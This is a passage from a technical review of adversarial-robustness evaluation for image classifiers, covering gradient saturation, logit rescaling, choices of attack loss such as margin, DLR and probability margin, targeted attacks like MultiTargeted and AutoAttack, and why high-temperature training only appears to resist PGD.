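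Very large logits are probably only part of the reason PGD can perform poorly against Mustafa's model, even though the model looks like a clear case of saturation. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with small steps left the model's accuracy at 17.04% with cross-entropy and 18.27% with the margin loss. With steps 20 times larger, accuracy was 4.39% and 4.42%, so step size mattered far more than the loss in those runs. If the cross-entropy gradient had simply vanished, the margin loss should have done much better than cross-entropy.

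### The Jitter loss

Jin and Rinard's model shows what each part of Jitter contributes. The loss first divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies them by 10 and applies softmax:

p̂ = softmax(10 z / max_j |z_j|)

This brings very large and very small logits into the same range. Instead of cross-entropy, the attack then uses the Euclidean distance between p̂ and the label vector, which has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. It adds random noise to p̂ at every step. Once it succeeds, it divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, which favours smaller changes.

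The noise helps only if the loss is changed too. Cross-entropy uses only the true-class probability, so noise on the other probabilities has no effect, and Schwinn and colleagues found no benefit from combining noise with cross-entropy. The straight-line distance weights each wrong class's probability in proportion to its noisy value, so noise can push a less probable class ahead for a step, letting the attack explore another boundary.

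An attack using plain cross-entropy left Jin and Rinard's model with 52.34% accuracy. Rescaling the logits reduced this to 18.29%, changing to the straight-line distance to 18.13%, and adding noise to 7.54%. With 200 steps and five restarts, accuracy fell to 1.03%, so nearly all of the model's apparent robustness came from the weakness of the attack.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest that near-zero logits weaken attacks because the loss changes very little from step to step. That shouldn't affect a sign step, which ignores the gradient's size. Auto-PGD does compare loss values when it decides whether to shorten its steps, but it can detect very small changes. When ten classes are almost equally probable, the loss is about 2.3, and single precision can represent differences of 2 × 10⁻⁷ at that value. The shares are a more plausible explanation for the weaker attacks.

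### What rescaling does to the direction

If an attacker multiplies every logit by a constant c, the gradient becomes

∇L_c = c (1 − p_y) Σ_{k≠y} q_k ∇(z_k − z_y)

where p_y and q_k now come from the rescaled logits. The pairwise directions haven't changed, so in exact arithmetic rescaling can turn the gradient only by changing the shares. Two wrong classes whose logits differ by 0.1 have shares in the ratio 1.1. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this to 2.7, and multiplying by 30 raises it to 20.

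*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used this remedy on a defence that weights its training images unequally. Multiplying the logits by 10 before the softmax made the attack more effective. Saturation therefore wasn't the main problem, because multiplication would have made it worse. The paper nevertheless says the multiplication helped by fixing zero gradients, and cites a plot in which zeros become rarer as α rises. The plot is apparently Croce and Hein's, but in their test α divides the logits.

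Jitter's rescaling is less simple, because its divisor depends on the image and the published code lets the gradient flow through it. If the true-class logit is positive and has the largest absolute value, the rescaled logit of class k is 10 z_k / z_y, whose gradient is proportional to

∇z_k − (z_k / z_y) ∇z_y

The true-class gradient has a weight of z_k / z_y instead of 1. In the toy dog and cat example, that weight is 2/4, which turns the feature direction for cat by 53 degrees, from (−0.5, −1) to (0.25, −0.5), even with only one wrong class. We therefore can't attribute the 34-point drop on Jin and Rinard's model to the shares alone. Another drawback of the divisor is that adding the same number to every logit changes this loss but not the classifier's probabilities.

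Yu and Xu's loss gives cleaner evidence because it can change the gradient's direction only through the shares and the rounding. It divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, which sets the gap to 1, and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Pang's defence has gaps below 1, so its gradient is not close to vanishing. Rescaling still lowered its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 61.43% to 53.85%, within about 0.1 points of its accuracy under the best known attack. On Atzmon's model, which has gaps in the thousands, the same loss lowered accuracy from 79.12% to 40.06%. The loss scales logits up when the gap is below 1 and down when it is above 1, so it can correct either an even mixture or a vanished gradient.

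### Rounding errors or shares

Yu and Xu attribute both improvements to smaller rounding errors. They ran PGD on a model trained with TRADES, with the rescaled gap fixed at a value T, and the attack was strongest when T was near 1. The rounding error they calculated for a two-class gradient was also smallest near T = 1 and grew as T approached zero.

However, their own check suggests that rounding did not cause the weakness at small T. They repeated the experiment in half, single and double precision, and the results followed much the same pattern, except for the point at which the gradient vanished completely. Double precision has rounding errors about four trillion times smaller than half precision, so it should have removed the weakness if rounding were the cause.

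The shares change with T in any number format. In the toy example, cat has a share of 0.52 at T = 0.1, 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.99995 at T = 10. At low T the wrong classes are almost tied, and at high T the runner-up has practically all the weight. An optimum in between would make sense if an attack benefits from both a clear leader and some contribution from the other classes.

Two years later, Yu and colleagues worked out a theory of the rounding errors, for targeted and untargeted attacks both before and after they succeed. For an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, they divide a fixed maximum error, 2⁻²³ in single precision, by the size of the runner-up's term in the gradient:

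c (1 − p_y) |∇(z_r − z_y)|

They then choose the scale c that makes this term largest and the relative error smallest. With unscaled logits and a pairwise gradient of length 1, the error bound reaches 100% at a gap of about 16, close to where software rounds the true-class term to zero. Assuming a fixed error is reasonable for 1 − p_y, which comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, but it overstates the error in the wrong-class probabilities, which keep seven significant digits until they are extremely small.

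The theory also doesn't separate rounding from the change in the shares. In one of its ten-class examples, the true class leads the runner-up by 0.2 logits and the next class by 1.3. Stretching the 0.2 gap to 1, as the 2023 loss does, raises the runner-up's share from 0.62 to 0.996, and the recommended scale raises it to 0.999. Either way, the attack becomes almost the same as a targeted attack on the runner-up.

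Choosing the scale from theory added little in practice. On CIFAR-10, the new loss usually lowered measured accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with the 2023 version, and it did slightly worse on two ImageNet models.

### When there is only one wrong class

In a classifier with two classes, the only wrong class always has a share of 1, so rescaling the logits can't make the shares more or less even. If rescaling affects an attack, it must do so for another reason. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a two-class language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*.

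The model's clean accuracy was 88.96% at every temperature. An attack that replaces words lowered this to 20.42% at the ordinary temperature, but only to 59.29% at a very low temperature, which pushed the average confidence to 99.98%. At a very high temperature, where the average confidence was 50.00007%, accuracy under attack was slightly better than at the ordinary temperature, at 25.17%. Against an attack that alters individual characters, accuracy was 20.11% at the ordinary temperature, 65.60% at the very low one and 32.18% at the very high one.

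Rounding could explain the result at high temperature. A confidence of 50.00007% is only about a dozen single-precision steps above one half, so an attack that uses probabilities has very few distinct values to compare. In exact arithmetic, an attack that picked the change with the largest effect would make the same choice at any temperature. Low confidence can therefore weaken an attack through rounding as well as through even shares, but rounding matters only when the logits are extremely close together.

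Saturation can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues traced extreme confidence in some adversarially trained models to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding that step to one training method raised accuracy under the word-replacement attack from 26.70% to 64.45%. Across their deliberately and accidentally overconfident models, recalibrating the temperature removed most of the apparent gain.

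### Diagnosing a high robust accuracy

These cases suggest four measurements on images that an attack failed to change. The logit gap is a better measure of confidence than p_y, which prints as 1 whether the gap is 20 or 20,000. The fraction of zero gradient entries shows whether the whole gradient has vanished, and the sum of the logit derivatives shows whether only the true-class term has. How evenly probability is spread across the wrong classes should be computed from their logits alone, with the highest subtracted before taking exponentials, because dividing p_k by 1 − p_y may mean dividing zero by zero under saturation. Finally, the attack should be rerun with the logits divided by factors such as 10, 100 and 1,000, and again with them multiplied by the same factors.

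Rescaling changes both the rounding and the shares. Comparing cross-entropy with the log-odds loss M can separate their effects, because M's exact gradient has the same direction but lacks the factor 1 − p_y. If sign-step PGD does much better with M than with cross-entropy from the same starting points, rounding is the problem. If the two losses do equally well and the shares are even, the mixture is more likely the problem.

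Some images show neither problem. The classifier may be robust on those images, or the attack may have failed for another reason, such as an unsuitable step size or a wrong class it never tried.

| Condition | Confidence | Zero gradient entries | Evenness of the shares | Dividing the logits | Multiplying the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even shares | Any level, often low | Few | Near the maximum | Makes the shares more even | Strengthens the attack, unless the tie is exact |
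| True-class term lost | Gap of about 17 to 87 | Few, but the logit derivatives don't cancel | Usually low | Strengthens the attack | Doesn't help, and eventually removes the whole gradient |
| Whole gradient lost | Gap above about 87 to 104 | Nearly all | Usually low | Strengthens the attack once the gap is small enough | Has no effect |
| Even shares and saturation together | Gap above about 17 | Few or nearly all, depending on the gap | Near the maximum | Restores the gradient, but it still favours no wrong class | Makes the saturation worse |
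| Neither | Gap below about 17 | Few | Low | Has little effect, or weakens the attack | Has little effect until the gap nears 17 |

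## Choosing an attack loss when cross-entropy gives no clear direction

When the wrong classes share the gradient evenly, an attacker can scale up the logits to make the shares less even, or replace cross-entropy with a loss that weights the classes differently. Most alternative losses put more weight on the runner-up. That helps if the runner-up's boundary is within the perturbation limit, but if it isn't, the attack may miss another class it could have reached. Running a separate attack on every wrong class avoids this risk but takes much more computation.

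### How each loss weights the wrong classes

The table covers an image that the classifier still gets right. In it, r is the runner-up, s is the next most probable wrong class, and each weight multiplies a pairwise direction ∇(z_k − z_y). The last column gives the weights for the first row of the three-class example, where the probabilities are 0.90 for the true class, 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the direction.

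| Loss | Formula | Weights on the wrong classes | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | p_k for every class | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Margin | z_r − z_y | 1 for r, 0 for the rest | 1, 0 |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (z_r − z_y) / (z_y − z_s) | 1 for r, −(z_y − z_r) / (z_y − z_s) for s, 0 for the rest | 1, −0.64 |
| Probability margin | p_r − p_y | p_r(1 + p_y − p_r) for r, p_k(p_y − p_r) for the rest | 0.90, 0.10 |
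| Guided | p_r − p_y + λ Σ_k (p_k − p_k⁰)² | Those of the probability margin, plus a part that depends on how far each probability has moved | Changes during the attack |
| Targeted on class t | z_t − z_y | 1 for t, 0 for the rest | 1, 0 for A; 0, 1 for B |

Each of these losses requires one forward and one backward pass through the network per step. The targeted loss takes more compute only because the attacker repeats the whole attack for each target.

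The margin loss compares the true class only with the most probable wrong class, so the other wrong classes don't affect its gradient, and the gradient doesn't shrink when the softmax saturates. But when several wrong classes are almost equally probable, a tiny lead determines which one the attack steers toward.

Croce and Hein designed DLR so that the loss stays the same if you add a constant to every logit or multiply them all by a positive number. Its denominator is the highest logit minus the third highest, which equals z_y − z_s while the classifier is still right. Because s has a negative weight, the attack lowers s relative to the true class while raising r. If A and B are tied in the three-class example, the true-class terms cancel and the feature direction is (−1.73, 0), which is sideways. A gains on the true class at only half the rate of a direct attack, but the tie breaks immediately.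 As A approaches the boundary, B's weight shrinks to zero and the direction becomes that of the margin loss.

This extra term may matter more than DLR's invariance to scale. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the signs of the margin loss's gradient, so PGD with a sign step on that loss would also take the same path in exact arithmetic. Yet DLR was a much stronger attack than the margin loss on Jin and Rinard's model, whose logits are all near zero. A plausible reason is that DLR can separate nearly tied classes.

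On more ordinary models DLR has no such advantage. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared DLR with the margin loss on 29 highly ranked RobustBench models. With PGD, the margin loss was the stronger attack on 28 of them, usually by less than a point. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, however, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR on some of the models and never more than 5 points stronger.

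The probability margin lies between cross-entropy and the margin loss. Compared with cross-entropy, it multiplies the runner-up's weight relative to any other wrong class by

1 + 1 / (p_y − p_r)

Compared with cross-entropy, the probability margin multiplies the runner-up's weight relative to the other wrong classes by about 2 when the classifier is confident. This factor grows without limit as the runner-up's probability approaches that of the true class. The attack therefore starts by pushing toward a mixture of wrong classes and ends as an attack targeted at the runner-up. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.01. The runner-up gets 10% of the weight on wrong classes under cross-entropy and 19% under the probability margin. Once the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, the runner-up's shares are 29% and 81%.

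Xie and colleagues found the probability margin stronger than cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on all 29 models. With Auto-PGD, it lowered measured accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 1.22 points more than the best of the other three. But the probability margin's gradient shrinks along with 1 − p_y, as cross-entropy's does, so it can fail on a saturated model.

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) had already used this loss as part of its guided attack, although Xie and colleagues present it as new. The guided loss adds a relaxation term, the squared distance between the current probabilities p_k and the clean image's probabilities p_k⁰. The gradient of this term weights each class's probability gradient by how much that probability has already changed. A class whose probability has risen quickly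 can therefore receive more weight than one that started higher but has changed less.

Suppose that in the three-class example the probabilities have moved from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.84, 0.09 and 0.07. A is still the runner-up, but B's probability has risen five times as much. The probability margin alone gives A 75% of the weight, while adding the relaxation term at λ = 25 gives A 51% and B 49%. The term is zero at the clean image, so the attack starts by adding random noise to the image. λ then falls steadily to zero so that the final steps use only the probability margin.

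On ten CIFAR-10 defences, one 100-step run of the guided attack was stronger than Auto-PGD with either cross-entropy or DLR. Its results were within 0.4 points of those from attacking the five most probable wrong classes separately, which took five times as many steps. But on an ImageNet model, adding explicit targets to the guided attack made it considerably stronger.

### Why following the runner-up can fail

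In Gowal and colleagues' example with one input value and three classes, each random start of a margin-loss attack has a 50% chance of heading towards the class it can't reach, so two starts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Attacking the two wrong classes separately also takes two runs, but always succeeds. In a second version, the reachable class scores higher than the other wrong class only near the left-hand limit, and two random starts succeed 25% of the time.

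To see how common such cases are, Gowal and colleagues drew a million linear classifiers with random weights and biases, keeping the single input and three classes and giving each attack two starts. When an adversarial example existed, regular PGD found one 96.16% of the time. If both wrong classes were reachable, PGD always succeeded, because they lay either in the same direction or on opposite sides, so every start led to one of them. If only one was reachable, its success rate fell to 92.39%. Attacking each wrong class in turn succeeded every time.

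PGD's success rate fell further when there were more classes but few of them were reachable. A robust classifier leaves few wrong classes reachable, so this weakness matters most for the models that researchers most want to test for robustness.

Gowal and colleagues proposed MultiTargeted, an attack that maximises z_t − z_y for one wrong class t at a time. They proved that for a linear model with C classes, C − 1 runs always find the best possible attack if the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The usual per-pixel limit satisfies this condition.

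The proof uses the fact that each difference z_t − z_y is linear in the input. Gradient ascent on a linear function over a convex set can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. The margin loss is the maximum of these differences, so it can have a separate peak for each class, and the peak the attack reaches depends on where it starts. The same is true of cross-entropy, which is a smooth version of that maximum. The attacker can find the global maximum of the margin loss by maximizing each difference separately and taking the largest result.

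The guarantee also holds for a network that is linear throughout the allowed region, but deep networks are only approximately linear there. Gowal and colleagues constructed some cases in which regular PGD is more likely to succeed and others in which MultiTargeted is. With equal numbers of gradient computations, MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD. On their MNIST model, PGD did better, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That model is much less linear around its inputs, so repeated starts helped more than changing the target.

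### The cost of trying every class

MultiTargeted needs nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, so attackers usually restrict it to the most probable wrong classes. On three of four CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models, Gowal and colleagues did better by targeting just the top two classes than by running regular PGD with the same budget.

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, targets nine classes. It consists of

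- untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, in 100 steps for each of the nine most probable wrong classes;
- targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, with the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The targeted version of DLR replaces z_r with z_t and has a different denominator:

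(z_t − z_y) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4) / 2)

Here z_π1, z_π3 and z_π4 are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. With the original denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target ranked third, because the numerator and denominator would be equal.

Croce and Hein chose targeted DLR because it left models with lower accuracy than untargeted DLR in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, sometimes by more than 10 points. The targeted attack had nine runs to the untargeted attack's five, which tilts the comparison somewhat in its favour. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine models. They kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted because that version worked best on defences with random components.

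*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) reports that AutoAttack takes 1,900 backward and 7,827 forward passes on an image that survives all four of its attacks. The paper's own attack, MALT, takes 1,000 backward and 900 forward passes, because it chooses targets more carefully and then uses only targeted Auto-PGD. MALT applies DeepFool's formula once at the clean image to estimate the distance to each of the 100 most probable wrong classes, then targets the nine nearest.

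On five ImageNet models, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack and broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus a few more. It broke two of the extra images by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, which AutoAttack never tried. But the extra images lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points, or three images in 5,000, so the top nine classes by probability almost always include one that works. MALT's ranking might improve with a different measure of gradient size, because MALT is motivated by Euclidean distance and these tests instead limited the change to each pixel value.

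Stopping early also saves time. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) tries wrong classes in order of probability and ends the search at the first success. This saves the most time on images that are easy to attack, but a robust image still requires a run for every selected class.

AutoAttack is still commonly used even though it requires a lot of computation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 images per model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces the computation by leaving out FAB, testing a quarter of the CIFAR images and cutting the steps from 100 to 40. Such reductions can make a model look more robust than it is, and *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) still lists poorly chosen attack settings among the causes of overestimated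 robustness.

### Whether these attacks are still untargeted

Researchers disagree about what to call an attack that tries several targets. Gowal and colleagues call MultiTargeted an untargeted attack with a different loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes much the same procedure, targeting every wrong class and reporting the easiest, as the best case of a targeted attack. The labels differ because the first is based on what counts as success and the second on what each run maximises.

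For measuring robust accuracy, it is better to classify an attack as targeted or untargeted by what counts as success than by whether its loss has a target. If any wrong answer counts, then cross-entropy, the margin loss and a series of targeted runs all estimate the same quantity, and the lowest result is the tightest upper bound. The margin loss also has a target at every step, which changes whenever a different wrong class becomes the most probable. Calling it targeted would leave few untargeted attacks apart from cross-entropy. Score-only attacks that switch to targeting the most probable wrong class partway through count as untargeted for the same reason.

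An evaluation that counts only one chosen class as a success can rank models differently from one that counts any wrong class. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-152 and a variant with extra layers meant to remove noise from the features. The variant had looked more robust under attacks on randomly chosen target classes, but the two networks were equally robust when MultiTargeted searched for any wrong class. The extra layers may have reduced the number of classes an attacker could reach, but not the number of images an attacker could get misclassified.

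### Starting broadly and then committing

Cross-entropy spreads the attack across several wrong classes when it should concentrate on one, while a runner-up loss such as the margin loss may focus it on one class too early. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) tests whether using one type of loss after the other helps.

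Their basic hybrid initialises Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, then uses DLR for the main run. Cross-entropy appears to supply only the first gradient, but Auto-PGD's first step is 2ε long, which is enough to move almost every pixel value to its limit. Cross-entropy therefore determines where in the allowed region the DLR search begins.

An extended hybrid adds a few steps before the main run, which maximise the negative of targeted DLR for the tenth-ranked class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from that class. Differentiating the loss shows that, while the classifier is still right, these steps also raise the second and third most probable wrong classes relative to the true one and give no weight to the most probable wrong class. The extra steps may help partly because they let the attack explore other classes before it settles on one.

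The table gives the robust accuracy of three WideResNet-28-10 models at ε = 8/255, under attacks with 100 steps and one start. The targeted attack is Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss.

| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Basic hybrid | Extended hybrid | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
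| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

The targeted attack took about seven times as long as the extended hybrid on CIFAR-10 (1,938 seconds against 275), nearly six times as long on CIFAR-100, and five times as long on Tiny ImageNet. The extended hybrid came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on eleven of the study's twelve models and was 0.7 points behind on the other, a classifier of house numbers. On four of the twelve models, Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the hybrid five starts, which reduced the time saved to less than half.

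The order of the losses matters. Starting with DLR and then switching to cross-entropy left the CIFAR-10 model with 69.55% accuracy, closer to the result for cross-entropy alone than for DLR alone. Cross-entropy is therefore useful early in the attack but poor at the end, when a wrong class has to score higher than the true one.

Xie and colleagues' probability margin attack (PMA) follows a similar plan. With one start, the published algorithm lowers p_y for the first 25 of 100 steps and increases p_r − p_y for the rest. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, so the first 25 steps follow exactly the cross-entropy direction. On the five models tested in both studies, accuracy under PMA is 0.02 to 0.11 points lower than under the extended hybrid. Differences this small could come from the random starts, so neither attack is clearly stronger.

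PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models in about 3% of the time. Xie and colleagues then added targeted Auto-PGD, which brought accuracy below AutoAttack's on every model in a quarter of the time. Yu and colleagues also note that a single attack can now outperform a set of attacks, but the PMA results suggest that attacking a few explicit targets still finds adversarial examples that PMA misses.

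An attack can also optimise several losses at once. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used eight, including cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and four formulas that earlier researchers had found by automated search. It lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.5 points more than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy with five starts across 12 CIFAR-10 models, and by 2.0 to 3.8 points more across 5 ImageNet models.

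About 60% of the adversarial examples analysed scored highly on all eight losses, so for most of these images the choice of loss hardly mattered. Among attacks with a single loss, the most successful always used a formula from the automated search, so the margin loss and DLR are probably not the best losses available, although they improve on cross-entropy.

### Whether more classes dilute the gradient

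In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's table, cross-entropy trails the targeted attack by 3.0 points with 10 classes, 5.3 with 100 and 6.2 with 200. The gap may grow because the additional classes take weight away from the runner-up. DLR, which gives those other classes no weight, differs from the targeted attack by only 0.8 to 1.2 points across the three datasets.

Part of the widening occurs because the models with more classes have more vulnerable images, which gives an attack more adversarial examples to miss. As a share of the images that the targeted attack broke, cross-entropy's shortfall is 12% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 18% on Tiny ImageNet. It still grows with the number of classes, but much less.

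The number of classes alone doesn't explain other results. The house-number classifier has only ten classes, yet its gap is 4.3 points. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the median gap between PGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack was 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models. Guo and colleagues' gains over cross-entropy were about as large on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet.

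The ImageNet tests used a limit of 4/255 instead of 8/255 and different architectures, so they don't rule out dilution. A thousand classes may also dilute the gradient less than their number suggests, because related classes such as dog breeds can pull the image in a common direction. The runner-up may also be a worse target when there are so many alternatives, which would explain why the probability margin, which focuses on one class gradually, had its largest advantage on ImageNet.

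The number of classes only roughly indicates how evenly the wrong classes share the probability. A better test would be to group one model's images by their effective number of wrong classes and compare the losses within each group. If dilution is responsible, cross-entropy should do worse than the other losses mainly on the images with the most even shares.

### A procedure for choosing the loss

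1. **Check for saturation.** Measure the gap between the true-class logit and the runner-up's on images that survived a first attack. If it exceeds about 17 in single precision, use the margin loss, DLR or the log-odds loss M. The probability margin and the guided loss need smaller logits first, so divide the logits as in the rescaling test.

2. **Count the classes.** With two classes, cross-entropy, the margin loss and the probability margin all give the same direction, so spend the budget on more starts. DLR needs at least three classes and its targeted version needs four. With up to about ten classes, maximise z_t − z_y for every wrong class if time allows.

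3. **With more classes, look at the shares.** If one wrong class has most of the weight, cross-entropy already resembles an attack on the runner-up, and changing to the margin loss will do little. If the shares are even, begin with cross-entropy and continue with DLR or the probability margin. The Jitter loss, which adds noise to the probabilities, is another way to reach less probable classes.

4. **Choose targets for the surviving images.** Rank the 100 most probable wrong classes by logit gap divided by gradient size and attack the first nine. For a per-pixel limit, measure gradient size by the sum of its absolute values.

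5. **Fit the attack to the available computing time.** One run of the extended hybrid or PMA is enough to compare models during development. For a published result, add the targeted runs and Square Attack, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. Report AutoAttack's figure as well, so that readers can compare the model with earlier ones.

6. **Try more starts.** If new random starts keep breaking images that every target failed on, the network is probably far from linear within the limit, as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was. Put the remaining budget into starts instead of further targets.

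## Judging defences that even out the wrong-class probabilities

If attacks work by following the most probable wrong class, a defender might try to train a classifier that gives all the wrong classes similar probabilities. Researchers have tried this by changing the softmax temperature, adding an entropy term to the loss, softening the labels and penalising large logits. These defences looked effective against the first attacks their designers tried, but where somebody has run stronger attacks, most of the gain has disappeared.

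### Training at high temperature

Xuan and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature τ during training and returned to τ = 1 for testing and for the attacks. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at eight temperatures between 0.1 and 100, and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. They used two attacks, each with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The first was 20-step PGD with cross-entropy. The second, which they call C&W after Carlini and Wagner, belongs to a family that normally works on the logits. The table gives the models' accuracies on CIFAR-10.

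| Training τ | ResNet-50, clean | PGD | C&W | Transformer, clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% | 98.06% | 89.07% | 31.89% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% | 98.23% | 97.10% | 38.21% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% | 98.07% | 97.87% | 38.26% |

At τ = 100, PGD lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by less than one percentage point. By comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, training at τ = 100 raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 73.65%. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy under PGD reached 54.60%.

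Xuan and colleagues trace this to what happens in training. At a low temperature, each update pushes an image's features away mainly from the closest wrong prototype. At a high temperature the wrong classes have similar probabilities, so the update pushes the features away from all of them about equally. The finished network then has no "error-prone class", the gradient points towards every wrong prototype at once, and PGD can't find a good direction. They add that the gradient is also small. (At one point the paper links the even case to a small τ. Yang (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data*, a thesis on the same experiments, has a large τ there, which fits the argument.)

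They concede that targeted attacks still succeed, but give no figures. They also exclude the DLR and FAB attacks from their claim because these select their own target class. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can use either one, so the claimed defence covers only attackers who happen to choose plain cross-entropy.

### The adversarial examples are still there

Yang reports more attacks on the same networks in an appendix. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the ResNet-50 trained at τ = 100 classified only 2.95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. About 92% of the test images therefore have adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, and PGD almost never found them. The transformer's accuracy was 3.08%. On CIFAR-100, the two networks' accuracies were 1.04% and 0.53%.

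The C&W attack in the table is too weak to show that a defended network is robust. On the ordinary network at τ = 1, it left 19.19% of images correctly classified, while PGD left none. The rise in accuracy under C&W to 37.32% therefore doesn't establish a partial defence. There is also some doubt about which network that figure belongs to, since Yang's appendix lists 37.32% for τ = 150 and 35.43% for τ = 100.

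### Why PGD failed

The robustness isn't real, but evenly spread wrong-class probabilities may still have misled the attack, as Xuan and colleagues believe. As evidence, they measured the Euclidean distance and cosine similarity between each CIFAR-10 test image's features and every wrong class's prototype, then calculated how much these varied across the wrong classes. The variance fell as the training temperature rose, but increased again at extreme temperatures.

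The distances covered very different ranges in different networks, so Xuan and colleagues mapped them to a common range before comparing. That step removes the scale, which the softmax depends on. Suppose two wrong-class logits differ by 10 in a network trained at τ = 100. During training, the softmax divides this difference by 100, so one class is only 1.1 times as probable as the other. At τ = 1, which the attacks used, the same class is 22,000 times as probable, and the runner-up has nearly all the weight in the mixture.

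Evening out the wrong-class probabilities also can't plausibly raise accuracy from 0% to 94%. In the ideal case, it lengthens the path to the boundary by a factor of at most 1.41, which protects only images whose boundary is already near the perturbation limit. Undefended networks usually have boundaries well inside that limit.

Saturation fits the results better. Xuan and colleagues kept τ = 1 in testing so that "attack gradients are not attenuated", but for these networks that choice attenuates them. As with defensive distillation, a network trained at τ = 100 needs logits about 100 times as large, and testing at τ = 1 no longer divides them by 100, so the softmax saturates.

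Saturation would also produce the sudden jump between τ = 10 and τ = 30. If the logit gap grows in proportion to the training temperature, a network with a gap of 5 at τ = 1 would have a gap of 50 at τ = 10 and 150 at τ = 30. The whole gradient becomes zero in single precision as the gap grows from 87 to 104, so this network's gradient would be nonzero at τ = 10 and zero at τ = 30. Any starting gap from about 3.5 to 8.7 gives the same pattern. When one wrong class dominates, those gaps correspond to a p_y between 0.97 and 0.9998, which is ordinary for a trained classifier. The transformer's accuracy had already jumped by τ = 10, so it would need a larger starting gap.

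Xuan and colleagues' charts of the logits before and after PGD are consistent with this. PGD lowers the true-class logit and raises the logit of a likely wrong class in networks trained at low temperatures, but it hardly changes the logits in those trained at high temperatures. This suggests a zero gradient, which leaves the image where it started, because an even gradient would still have lowered the true-class logit relative to the others.

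Another of Yang's attacks gives an indirect sign that the logits grew. This version of C&W minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus 0.01 times a term based on the logits, so multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect as raising that weight to 1. The ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack was 83.18% at τ = 0.1, 19.09% at τ = 1, 3.14% at τ = 10 and 0.53% at τ = 100, as one would expect if the logits grew with τ. The transformer's accuracy, however, rose from 58.63% at τ = 1 to 69.74% at τ = 100.

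The success of targeted attacks doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a targeted attack avoids both problems. Choosing a target settles which wrong class to move toward, and the cross-entropy for that class has a large gradient even when the classifier is confident in the true class, so the attack also avoids saturation.

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports the measurements that would show whether saturation or even wrong-class shares protected the network: the gap between the two highest logits, the fraction of gradient entries that are exactly zero, and the wrong-class shares at τ = 1. Dividing the logits of the τ = 100 network by 100 and rerunning PGD could largely settle the question, because the division would restore a vanished gradient and make the shares more even. If accuracy collapsed, saturation had been protecting the network. If it stayed near 94%, even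 shares would become a much more credible explanation. PGD with the log-odds loss M would be a useful second check.

### Temperature within adversarial training

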